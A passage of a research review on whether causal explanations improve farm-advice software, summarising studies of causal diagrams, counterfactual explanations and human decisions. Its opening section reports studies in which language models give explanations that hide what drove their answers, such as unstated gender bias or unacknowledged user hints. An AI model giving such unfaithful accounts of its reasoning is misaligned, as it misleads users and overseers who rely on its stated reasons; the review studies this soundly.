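A language model would readily add such a reason, because it generates text that fits what came before, and a reason fits well after a recommendation. The reason may be correct, since the model learned from a lot of writing about farming. But it might not come from a causal graph or an effect estimate for the farm, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether it does.

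A model's stated reason may not be what led to its recommendation. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Walk the Talk?* by changing one detail of a question at a time and comparing the effect on the answer with the reasons given. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. On medical questions, newer models also gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced them.

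*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Young added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's choice, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are often all that users read. The exact rates depend on the method used to classify responses. In one comparison, three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

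A farmer could easily give such a hint by mentioning a plan to use the high rate. The model might then recommend that rate because of the hint but list only agronomic reasons.

There is also evidence that stated reasons contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps to predict its answers to similar questions. They measured the gain as

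(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

so that 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no help. All 18 models they tested scored above zero, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five of the predicting models got the next answer wrong. GPT-5.2, for example, let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved.

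The two sets of results are compatible, because an explanation can reveal much of what drives a model's answers and still omit the decisive factor in a given case. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a test of faithfulness based on a single response is unreliable. These studies also predate the strongest current models.

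Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. If a language model recommends the high rate because it associates poor soil with more nitrogen, and its explanation accurately includes this reason, the farmer still doesn't know how much grain the nitrogen will add.

A safer design uses the language model only to put the results of a causal analysis into words. The analysis produces the estimate, the cost comparison and the assumptions. Software can then compare the text with the list of facts, as CoNS-Explorer does, and reject any reason that isn't on the list. This check catches reasons that the language model made up, but it doesn't catch a wrong arrow in the causal graph, which would put a false reason on the list.

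## Whether causal information improves people's decisions

A farmer can understand an explanation without making a better decision because of it. The most direct evidence comes from a series of online experiments by Samantha Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Stevens Institute of Technology, Jessecae Marsh, a psychologist at Lehigh University, and their colleagues. The experiments covered health, money and everyday life, but not farming. American adults read short stories about someone with a problem and chose the best advice from a few options. Some also saw causal information. The researchers had designated one answer as correct, and they compared how often each group chose it.

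### Familiar and unfamiliar topics

Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, began with a question about body weight, a topic most Americans have thought about. In the question, Jane has just started college and wants to avoid gaining weight. Participants chose whether she should take a 30-minute walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it affects weight most directly. A third of the 1,718 participants saw only the question. Another third also read a short text about what raises and lowers body weight, and the rest saw the same information in a diagram with a plus or minus sign on each arrow.

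Both the causal text and the causal diagram made people's answers less accurate. With neither, 88.8% of people chose the diet, compared with 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram. Most of the extra mistakes were choices of the weekend walk. People who called the diagram helpful were no more accurate than people who did not, so asking users whether they find an explanation helpful is a poor test of whether it improves their decisions.

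The second experiment used a less familiar topic, type 2 diabetes. In the scenario, Bob has the condition and is meeting friends at a burger restaurant. The best option combined a chicken salad with a bike ride, which addresses two causes of high blood sugar. Among people without diabetes, a simple causal diagram raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among the 23 participants with type 2 diabetes, 8 of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and 5 of 10 with it. This difference was not statistically significant, and one more correct answer in the diagram group would have almost erased it.

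Two more experiments repeated these questions and added new ones.

| Experiment and topic | Participants | Correct, no causal information (%) | Correct, text (%) | Correct, diagram (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Weight | General public | 88.8 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| 2: Managing diabetes | Without diabetes | 69.9 | Not tested | 86.6 |
| 2: Managing diabetes | With type 2 diabetes | 61.5 | Not tested | 50.0 |
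| 3: Weight | General public | 89.1 | 81.3 | 77.4 |
| 3: Managing diabetes | Without diabetes | 66.9 | Not tested | 86.6 |
| 4: Preventing diabetes | Without diabetes | 68.9 | 56.8 | 74.7 |
| 4: Preventing diabetes | With type 2 diabetes | 100 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

The third experiment also asked people how confident they were. On the weight question, 82.6% were very confident without causal information, 73.6% with the text and 69.5% with the diagram. On the diabetes question, the diagram raised this share from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without the disease. So confidence rose and fell with accuracy, which is better than an explanation that makes people wrong but confident. But Zheng and colleagues point out that their participants had to choose an answer. Outside an experiment, someone who loses confidence may put off the decision.

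The fourth experiment added a question about James, who is close to retirement and wants to reduce the risk to his savings. Accuracy fell from 70.3% without causal information to 58.0% with it, whether or not people had made investment choices for their own retirement. Question difficulty doesn't explain why the information lowered accuracy on this question but raised it on the one about Bob, because about 70% of people without the information answered each correctly.

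The same people correctly solved about 80% of made-up problems about conveyor belts, robots and telepathic aliens, so they could evidently read causal text and diagrams. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people have difficulty when they must combine new causal information with what they already believe. Experienced people did not seem to skip the information, since they spent as long on the questions as everyone else.

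### What people know and what they think they know

Stevens Institute of Technology said in a press release that people with diabetes "did much worse" with the new information. The fourth experiment supports this, but the second doesn't. In the fourth, all 7 people with diabetes who saw no causal information were right, compared with 5 of the 12 who saw some. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on 19 people, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

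The benefit for inexperienced people is also less certain than the second and third experiments suggest. In the fourth, the diagram's advantage for people without diabetes could easily have been chance. Kleinberg and Marsh (2020), in *Tell me something I don't know*, gave people without diabetes five questions about the disease, and diagrams lowered their accuracy from 74.8% to 60.1% in one experiment and from 72.1% to 58.6% in another. A likely reason is that the diagrams contained more information than each question needed. Zheng and colleagues had drawn a simple diagram for the one question about Bob, whereas Kleinberg and Marsh used one six-factor diagram for the questions about managing diabetes and another for those about preventing it.

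Kleinberg and Marsh also found a way to remove the harm. They had some participants explain, step by step, how people develop diabetes and how treatment controls it before answering the questions. People who try this usually discover that they know less than they thought, and these participants' ratings of their own understanding fell from 4.63 to 4.24 on a seven-point scale. Participants without diabetes then answered 70.6% of the questions correctly with a diagram and 71.2% without one. A 24-question quiz about diabetes worked equally well, whether or not people learned their scores. Neither exercise made a diagram better than no diagram, and the explanation exercise had no significant effect on people who had diabetes.

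Experience, knowledge and belief in one's own knowledge are different things. In Zheng and colleagues' finance question, people who scored higher on a short financial quiz chose better, but people who rated their own knowledge highly did not. Korshakova and Kleinberg (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams*, found that actual knowledge was associated with more accurate decisions about diabetes, while perceived knowledge was associated with less accurate ones. Simpler diagrams helped people regardless of what they already knew.

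### Diagrams cut down to the decision

Kleinberg and Marsh (2021), in *It's Complicated*, tested whether irrelevant information was the problem. They used a simplified version of a British government map of the causes of obesity, the full version of which has more than 100 variables. In the study, 263 people answered questions about body weight with the whole simplified map, only the path relevant to the question, or no diagram. Accuracy was 84.1% with only the relevant path, 68.1% with the whole simplified map and 68.3% with no diagram.

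People also did better with the small diagrams than with the large ones (81.4% versus 62.6%) on a made-up topic, an alien dance contest. They had no prior beliefs about the contest, so a large diagram can hinder people even when they don't have to reconcile it with what they already believe.

A second experiment kept the whole map but coloured the relevant path orange for some participants. The researchers later repeated both tests on 12 topics, including saving money, buying a house and deciding whether to vote. They also tried adding just two variables and two arrows to each small diagram.

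| Topics and participants | No diagram (%) | Whole diagram (%) | Relevant path only (%) | Whole diagram, path highlighted (%) | Relevant path and two extra variables (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 263 people | 68.3 | 68.1 | 84.1 | – | – |
| 12 topics, 300 people | 59.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | – | – |
| Weight, 253 people | 65.4 | 61.5 | – | 75.7 | – |
| 12 topics, 300 people | 65.8 | 65.1 | – | 81.1 | – |
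| 12 topics, 400 people | 54.0 | 58.6 | 74.6 | – | 63.3 |

People never did significantly better with the whole diagram than with no diagram. Highlighting the relevant part helped about as much as cutting the rest, although its advantage over no diagram fell just short of significance on the weight questions. This suggests that people have trouble working out which part of a diagram matters for their decision. If their only difficulty were reconciling the diagram with their beliefs, highlighting should not have helped, because it left the content unchanged.

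The two extra variables should have helped people rule out a wrong answer, but they cut accuracy by 11 percentage points, which looks too large an effect to generalise. Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg (2023), in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, tested diagrams of six sizes on 598 people. Accuracy was 76% with two variables, 75% with three, 76% with five, 73% with seven, 71% with nine and 70% with eleven. They call the decline linear, but accuracy hardly changed between two and five variables. Their larger diagrams mostly added detail to the same story, which may be less distracting than adding an arrow about a different topic. Everyone in this experiment saw a diagram, so we can't tell whether a diagram with eleven variables was better than no diagram.

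In a second experiment with 797 people, 74% of answers were correct when the diagram had a feedback loop, in which two variables affect each other, compared with 69% when it didn't. So accuracy depends on more than the diagram's size.

These results pose a problem for research on causal discovery. Korshakova and colleagues reviewed 234 papers on causal discovery methods from five leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2022. Most judged a method by how accurately it recovered the true graph, and none tested whether a person could use the result. An algorithm scores better when it finds more of the true arrows, but a farmer may find the graph less useful if an adviser passes on all of it.

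People don't always ask for the information that would help them. In another experiment, 800 people could choose what to see before each of the 12 questions.

| What people chose to see | Share of choices (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant path only | 42 | 80.2 |
| Relevant path and two extra variables | 23 | 77.0 |
| No diagram | 21 | 64.6 |
| Whole diagram | 14 | 69.7 |

The two extra variables now made only a small, nonsignificant difference. But these people chose their own diagrams, as farmers choose their own nitrogen rates, so those who chose the small diagrams may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their answers. Average confidence was highest when people chose no diagram, but more confident people were slightly less accurate overall.

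A cut-down causal diagram can also steer people towards a poor choice. Kleinberg and Marsh asked people to advise Daniel, who wants to lose weight and spends his weekends cooking and watching television. With no diagram, 96.4% advised him to add vegetables to his recipes, and only one person advised him to fast-forward through the commercials. Among those shown just a chain from food advertisements through diet to body weight, 54.5% chose skipping the commercials and 44.3% chose the vegetables. Among those shown the full diagram, 84.6% chose the vegetables.

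An action at the start of a causal chain works only if every later step also happens. If skipping advertisements improved someone's diet half the time, and a better diet reduced weight 80% of the time, skipping advertisements would reduce weight only 40% of the time. The small diagram contained no such numbers and made the advertisements look like the root cause. Earlier studies had found that people like to intervene on root causes.

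### Mixing causal information with one's own knowledge

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people to explain their choices in writing. Everyone answered one question about weight, one about retirement savings and two about diabetes. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned them to receive causal information as text, as a diagram or not at all. Accuracy was 61.6% with no causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. The difference between text and diagram could be due to chance.

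People in all three groups brought in outside considerations, such as side effects and how easy an action would be to keep up, but they didn't always agree about them. One participant rejected a healthy diet as the hardest option, while another chose it as one of the easiest. Without causal information, people who mentioned prior knowledge, personal experience or feasibility were right more often. With a diagram, none of these reasons clearly predicted accuracy. The abstract goes further, linking such reasoning to worse decisions when people have causal information. However, the supplement by Kleinberg and colleagues gives positive coefficients for all three reasons with both text and diagrams, though most are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

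The article also concludes that people did best when they relied wholly on their own knowledge or wholly on the information, and struggled when they had to reconcile the two. The supplement supports only part of this explanation, although it is a plausible one for the whole series of experiments. Among people who read the text, those whose beliefs partly matched it were less accurate. Those whose beliefs didn't match it at all were more accurate, but these made up only 2% to 5% of responses to each question.

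The diagram results contradict the conclusion that mixing sources causes bad decisions. People who relied wholly on the diagram did worse, with about 60% lower odds of a correct answer, and a partial match with their beliefs made no measurable difference. The difficulty of the questions may explain this. Complete reliance on the information was most common on a deliberately hard question about low blood sugar, at 33% of responses, compared with 1% on the weight question. People may have relied on the diagram because they found the question hard, and answered incorrectly for the same reason. The effect of mixing sources on decisions is therefore still unclear.

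Participants' impressions were again a poor guide to the diagram's effect. On the weight question, participants tended to agree that the diagram had increased their confidence (an average of 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 7). But when Zheng and colleagues compared separate groups on that question, people who saw a diagram were less confident than people who didn't.

### What counts as a correct answer

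In all these experiments, accuracy means agreement with the researchers, some of whose answers are open to dispute. One question in the 2025 study concerned Robert, who has high blood pressure and a mother with diabetes. The researchers counted taking blood-pressure medication as the correct way to reduce his risk of diabetes, and walking instead of driving twice a month as wrong. One participant chose exercise because they believed "we're overmedicating people". That is a preference about treatment and doesn't necessarily come from misunderstanding the causes. Similarly, Jane's weekend walk would do her some good, and the weight diagram showed the direction of each effect but not its size.

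This objection weakens the claim that causal information led to worse decisions, but it doesn't account for the effect. The researchers assigned the information at random, so something about it made people less likely to give the answer that most would otherwise have given. On the weight question, that answer was also standard health advice.

The gains from small diagrams raise a different problem, because a diagram that shows only the path to the correct answer nearly gives the answer away. In one of Korshakova and colleagues' questions, an overworked businessman needs to manage his time. The smallest diagram has an arrow from "delegation" to "effective time management", and the correct option is to hire more employees and delegate technical tasks. A participant could get this right by matching words. Korshakova and colleagues suggest that such matches may be harder to find in larger diagrams.

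An experiment to test whether the causal content helps would need another group that receives only the recommendation "delegate more". If that group did just as well, the arrow would not have improved people's decisions. This comparison matters for farm advice because the farmer gets the recommendation with or without an explanation.

The experiments differ from farm advice in other ways. The participants advised fictional people, answered in minutes, lost nothing if they were wrong and never saw the consequences. The researchers drew the diagrams, largely from published guidance, so no AI system was involved. According to the grants database Grantome, Kleinberg's group planned to test its methods with patients and their healthcare providers in local clinics, in a project funded by the US National Science Foundation. Patients making decisions about their own diabetes would be a better comparison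 for farmers, because they know their own case and live with the result.

### What this suggests for farmers

No farmers took part in these experiments, so applying the results to them is an inference. Farmers resemble the participants who answered questions on familiar topics, since they have usually watched the same fields for years and have firm beliefs about them. Those beliefs can be more accurate than the experts', as they were in the Nepalese study of conservation agriculture. An explanation that makes farmers doubt a correct belief could therefore do harm.

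A simple calculation shows how much depends on the farmers' starting point. Let p be the share of farmers who would choose well without the explanation. Suppose it corrects a share h of those who would have chosen badly, and misleads a share k of those who would have chosen well. The share choosing well then changes by

(1 − p) × h − p × k

An explanation may correct a share h of the farmers who would otherwise choose badly and mislead a share k of those who would otherwise choose well. If half the farmers would choose well without the explanation, it helps overall as long as h is larger than k. If 90% would, h has to be more than nine times k. With h = 0.3 and k = 0.05, the share choosing well rises by 12.5 percentage points in the first group and falls by 1.5 in the second. Causal explanations are therefore most promising where farmers face something new, such as an unfamiliar crop or pest,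 and riskiest for routine decisions that most farmers already make well.

It also seems sensible to ask farmers what they would do, and why, before showing them the explanation. In Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments, people without diabetes were protected from the harm when they first explained the topic themselves, but this did not clearly help people with diabetes, whom farmers resemble more. The farmers' answers would still help the adviser, because they may include facts that the causal model lacks, as when a farmer wants to hold back nitrogen because the field floods.

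The adviser should probably show only the part of the causal graph that bears on the decision, or highlight that part in the full graph. For the nitrogen advice on poor soil, this means showing the effect of the higher rate on yield, weighed against its cost. The adviser can leave out the weather and the causes of leaching until the farmer asks. Participants in the CoNS-Explorer study similarly wanted a short answer first and details on demand. But a shorter explanation may reduce trust somewhat. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people trusted a causal model less when it omitted something they expected to see.

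Deciding which causal information is relevant takes more care on a farm than in these experiments, where each question had one goal and one designated answer. A diagram of nitrogen and yield would be enough for a farmer growing wheat for animal feed, but a grower of milling wheat needs one that also shows the path through protein.

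## Whether causal explanations help people understand an AI system

In their experiments, Kleinberg, Marsh and their colleagues gave people causal facts about weight, money or diabetes, but did not involve an AI system. A farmer who uses recommendation software has to understand the program as well as the field.

Understanding an AI system can mean being able to predict its output, feeling that one understands it, or knowing more about the domain it deals with. A person can have some of these without the others. For example, the nitrogen-only forecaster predicts lower yields for heavily fertilised fields. A farmer could learn to predict its output perfectly within minutes and feel that they understand such a simple program, yet wrongly conclude that nitrogen lowers yields.

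Most of the relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2023, before today's AI models, and used simple or invented systems. They are evidence about how people read explanations.

### What "causal explanation" means in these studies

Many user studies call an explanation causal if it contains the word "because", as in "because you asked for a high amount, your loan application was not approved". This sentence states a rule in the lender's software. It isn't based on a causal model of lending and doesn't indicate whether the applicant could repay a smaller loan more easily. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) follow psychologists in using the term for any statement of the form "A because of B". They acknowledge that AI researchers often reserve it for cases where a causal model exists.

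Results about "because" sentences therefore show whether the wording matters, but not how people respond to a claim such as "The high rate will add 2 t/ha on your soil." Studies usually compare "because" sentences with counterfactual explanations, such as "If you had asked for a lower amount, your application would have been approved."

### Comparing "because" with "if"

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested both wordings on 127 people, using an invented app called SafeLimit. The app uses a standard formula to judge whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Its five inputs are the units drunk, the person's weight and gender, how long they drank, and whether their stomach was full.

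Participants first guessed the app's decision for 40 people and saw the right answer after each guess. One group read a counterfactual explanation with each answer, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new people, without feedback or explanations.

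| Explanation | Correct predictions, both phases (%) | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| "Because" | 61.4 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People given counterfactual explanations made significantly better predictions than people given no explanation, but only by about two more correct answers in 40. The group given "because" sentences scored in between and did not differ significantly from either of the others. People given counterfactual explanations were clearly more satisfied with their explanations, and trusted the app more, than people given "because" sentences, but neither group differed significantly on either rating from people given no explanation.

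Warren and colleagues worry that people could come to trust a system they do not understand if they like its explanations but learn little from them. In this experiment, the ratings may partly reflect how much information each sentence contained. "Because he drank 4 units" repeats a number from the table on the screen, whereas the counterfactual adds that 3 units would have been acceptable.

People also found some inputs easier to learn about than others. Their predictions were more accurate when a question drew attention to gender or a full stomach than to a number such as weight, whichever explanation they had read. Farmers might likewise find a rule about "poor" and "good" soil easier to learn than one about the percentage of organic matter, although nobody tested this.

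### Familiar and unfamiliar apps

Celar and Byrne made the two wordings more alike by leaving out the numbers. People read either that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, or that she was under it because she drank little. Half of the participants used SafeLimit, and half used ChemSafe, an invented app that judges whether chemicals are safe to handle. ChemSafe had the same cases and logic as SafeLimit, but with pH in place of units of alcohol and an exposure limit in place of body weight.

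In each of four experiments, a new set of people rated the explanations for 16 cases and then judged 16 new cases without explanations. Some predicted the app's decision, and others decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical if the case were their own. In two of the experiments, the researchers reversed all the app's decisions and explanations, so that it cleared drunk people to drive.

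| Experiment | Participants | App's decisions | Task | Agreement with the app, alcohol (%) | Agreement with the app, chemicals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | Correct | Predict the app | 66 | 56 |
| 2 | 173 | Correct | Decide for oneself | 63 | 57 |
| 3a | 184 | Reversed | Predict the app | 42 | 52 |
| 3b | 186 | Reversed | Decide for oneself | 43 | 53 |

Guessing would give 50%. The four groups add up to 720 people, although the article's abstract gives a total of 731.

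In the first experiment, people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than "because" sentences but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. When the alcohol app's decisions were reversed, people did worse than guessing because they predicted what a correct app would decide. Much of their apparent understanding of SafeLimit must therefore have come from ordinary knowledge about alcohol.

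A rough calculation separates prior knowledge from learning about the app. Suppose prior knowledge adds k percentage points to the 50% guessing rate when the app is correct and subtracts k when it is reversed, while experience with the app adds l in both cases. For alcohol, 50 + l + k = 66 and 50 + l − k = 42, so k is 12 and l is 4. For chemicals, k is 2 and l is 4. People seem to have learned equally little about both apps from 16 explained cases. This calculation assumes a reversed app is as easy to learn as a correct one, which may be wrong. But it suggests a farmer who predicts a recommender's advice well may mostly be predicting what any good agronomist would recommend.

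Counterfactual explanations led to better answers than "because" sentences only in the second experiment. Celar and Byrne conclude that counterfactuals help people with their own decisions, but the breakdown by outcome suggests that they made people readier to drive or handle the chemical whether or not it was safe. The counterfactual group agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often than the "because" group when it was safe to go ahead, but about 8 points less often when it was unsafe. They did better overall only because the difference was larger in the safe cases. Celar and Byrne suggest instead that explanations make the strongest impression when they mention a bad outcome.

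### Explanations from real causal models

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) used a causal model to explain a program that had learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II by trial and error. The researchers drew the causal graph by hand, and software estimated the model's equations from the program's games. If someone asked why the program was building supply depots and not barracks, the software compared the causal chains that start from the two actions. It answered that more depots were needed to reach the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

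The researchers divided 120 people evenly among four groups. Participants watched five clips of the game, and those in the explanation groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then predicted the program's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) |
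|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Only the variable that the action would increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than one-variable explanations or no explanation, but the more detailed causal explanations did not. This is good evidence that a causal model can help people predict what a system will do. However, the causal explanations also named the program's goal, and knowing the goal could account for part of the gain, even without the chain of causes leading to it.

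Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the one-variable explanations. However, neither their ratings of how well they understood the program nor their trust in it differed significantly between the two types.

In *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), software learns the arrows from recorded games, although experts still choose the variables. The system produces a global graph that summarises all the games and a local model for the current moment, with a number on each arrow for the size of the effect. Both describe how the game-playing program tends to behave, but Zhang and colleagues stress that neither describes its internal reasoning.

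Eight experienced strategy-game players tried the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the local models an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the program, and the global graph 4.50. With eight raters, that difference is equivalent to one person giving one extra point. The gap was wider for whether the explanations contained enough information (4.38 versus 3.75). One player pointed out that users might miss the direction of the effects, which the global graph leaves out.

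Ratings like these can help a designer find a confusing display or choose between two layouts. But they can't show that people have understood, since a clear explanation of the wrong causes could get the same scores. One player was puzzled by two arrows that formed a loop until the experimenter explained them. Ratings collected after such help provide little evidence of how a user would manage alone.

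The players also took a short prediction test. They gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the local models and 4 out of 8 with SHAP scores and access to earlier moments of the game. The result comes from four players, who each answered under both conditions and did better with the local models. If the models made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur about one time in eight. One question was which friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and players could probably read the answer off the graph. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

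### How explanations change beliefs about the world

A person can learn to predict a program's output and still draw the wrong conclusions about the things the program makes predictions about. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations encourage this mistake.

They asked people to advise Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. An invented AI system predicted whether someone earns at least £30,000 a year. The first experiment randomly assigned 93 people to three groups:

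- The control group (30 people) considered factors related to salary, with no mention of AI.
- The prediction group (31 people) learned that the system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group (32 people) also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted at least £30,000.

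Some of the nine factors could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others were probably irrelevant, such as an office plant, or were more likely to result from a high salary, such as a penthouse apartment. For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with it to earn more, and how confident they were. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more. Unlike the question about expectations, which concerns association, this one concerns the effect of an intervention.

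The explanations made people significantly more willing to recommend the factors than those in either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both). They did not significantly change people's expectations compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.36). So people became more willing to recommend buying an office plant without seeing it as a better sign of a high salary. Recommendations rose for most factors, but not for an advanced degree or the choice between the public and private sector, which people already recommended strongly.

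The shift was small, with group membership accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers (an effect size of 0.03). A small average shift can still matter when many people read such explanations and the action is expensive.

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people, but half of each group also read a corrective note about correlation and causation. In the explanation group, the note warned that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with higher salaries does not necessarily cause them, and that the explanations were also about those correlations. The other groups saw shorter versions.

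The explanations again increased recommendations, and the note reduced them (p = 0.01) to roughly the level among people who saw only the prediction. But this time the prediction alone also increased recommendations. People who saw both the explanations and the note still recommended the factors more than people who read the note without hearing about an AI system (p = 0.002). The note therefore seems to have removed the extra influence of the explanations, but not the influence of the AI system as a whole.

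Tešić and Hahn measured what people would recommend, which is only an indirect sign of what they believe about causes, and their participants had nothing at stake. Still, a farmer who is told that the yield forecast would be higher with more leaf nitrogen could make the same mistake and become more willing to pay for a late spray that adds no grain.

A warning about correlation is easy to add to such a forecast and worth including. But if people read explanations causally even when the model does not justify it, it is safer to give them explanations that are correct when read that way. This may be the best argument from these experiments for basing advice on a causal model.

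### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies give only mixed support to the earlier results. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Participants saw the model's prediction either alone or with one of three explanations: feature scores, an ordinary counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. For each feature, the interval version gives a range of values that would change the prediction, instead of a single value.

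While the prediction was on the screen, only the interval group estimated the true prices significantly better than the group without explanations. But ordinary counterfactuals came close to a significant benefit (p = 0.079), and the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another. Röber and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that they clearly show the superiority of intervals.

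Participants then saw new houses without the model's prediction or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the price the model would predict. No type of explanation significantly improved either estimate. The interval explanations therefore seem to have helped people use a prediction they could see, without teaching them much about the model or house prices. This result does not confirm the advantage that Warren and colleagues found for ordinary counterfactuals, but the study is not a close replication, because participants estimated prices rather than predicting yes-or-no decisions.

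People don't consistently prefer counterfactual explanations either. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on features. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) had 17 people compare explanations of a smart home's actions, such as turning on a lamp. Participants favoured "because" sentences when time was short and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. The study measured only preference. The smart home's rules also controlled the lamp, so an explanation of the software correctly explained why the lamp turned on.

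The work closest to farm advice comes from Ireland. *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022) used a simulated app for predicting grass growth on dairy farms to compare counterfactual explanations, about how a past outcome could have been different, with "prefactual" ones, about how a future outcome could be different. Dai's thesis, *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), sponsored by the Irish agricultural agency Teagasc, reports two experiments that made the same comparison with a mock decision-support app. The two kinds of explanation were equally effective at helping people understand the app, and people found them equally satisfying. An adviser can therefore probably phrase an explanation in terms of next season, which suits a recommendation better, without making it harder to understand.

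Dai also found that people's accuracy depended on whether they were predicting an outcome from its causes or inferring a cause from an outcome. A farmer may therefore be better or worse at predicting what an app will forecast for a field than at using it to find out why last year's grass grew badly, and a test of one skill would not measure the other.

Farmers may also need explanations that cover more than one case. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) grew out of focus groups in which dairy farmers tried models that predict disease in animals. It criticises the usual assumption that a user sees a single prediction in isolation.

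### The gap between felt and measured understanding

Few of these studies measured all three kinds of understanding.

| Study | Predicting the system | Feeling that one understands | Knowing the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Yes | Satisfaction and trust only | Not separated from predicting the app |
| Celar and Byrne | Yes (experiments 1 and 3a) | Helpfulness and confidence only | Own decisions, scored against the app |
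| Madumal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, with 8 people | Yes | No |
| Tešić and Hahn | No | No | Beliefs about what raises salaries |
| Röber and colleagues | Yes | No | Estimates of true prices |
| Trapp and colleagues | No | Preference only | No |

People's opinions of an explanation do not always match how well it helps them predict a system. Warren and colleagues' participants liked counterfactual explanations much better than "because" sentences but did not predict the app significantly better with them. The StarCraft participants predicted the program better with causal explanations but did not feel that they understood it better. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites a study by Wang and Yin in which counterfactual explanations improved predictions but did not reliably raise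 people's confidence. Developers who choose between explanations by asking users which one is clearer could therefore reject the one users would learn more from.

A test with farmers should measure each kind of understanding separately. Farmers could predict the software's recommendation for new fields, rate how well they understand it, and estimate how much grain the extra nitrogen would add on poor soil, which researchers could check against a field trial. The prediction part could follow *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which used 20 practice cases with feedback, 20 test cases without it, and a survey at the end. The study also varied how accurately the explanations marked the evidence behind the AI's decisions, from 55% to 100%. A farm version could give some farmers an explanation based on a causal graph with a wrong arrow. If they rated it as highly as other farmers rated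 the correct one, the ratings would not help detect that mistake.

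## Whether causal explanations lead people to trust advice when they should

A farmer with calibrated trust follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice, so a test of calibration needs to include both. Many studies only ask people how much they trust a system. For example, the eight players who tried Zhang and colleagues' causal graphs rated the local models 4.75 out of 5 for reliability on average, but they never had to accept or reject any advice. Such ratings can also differ from what people do. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots, cites research in which features of a task changed how often people relied on an AI without changing how much they said they trusted it.

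### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Suppose an app recommends the high or the low nitrogen rate for each of 100 fields, and farmers can't tell which recommendations are right. At first they follow 60% of them. After the app adds an explanation that sounds convincing, they follow 80%, though they still can't tell which ones are right.

| Right recommendations | Share followed (%) | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
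|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | 60 | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| 75 of 100 | 80 | 60 | 5 | 65 |
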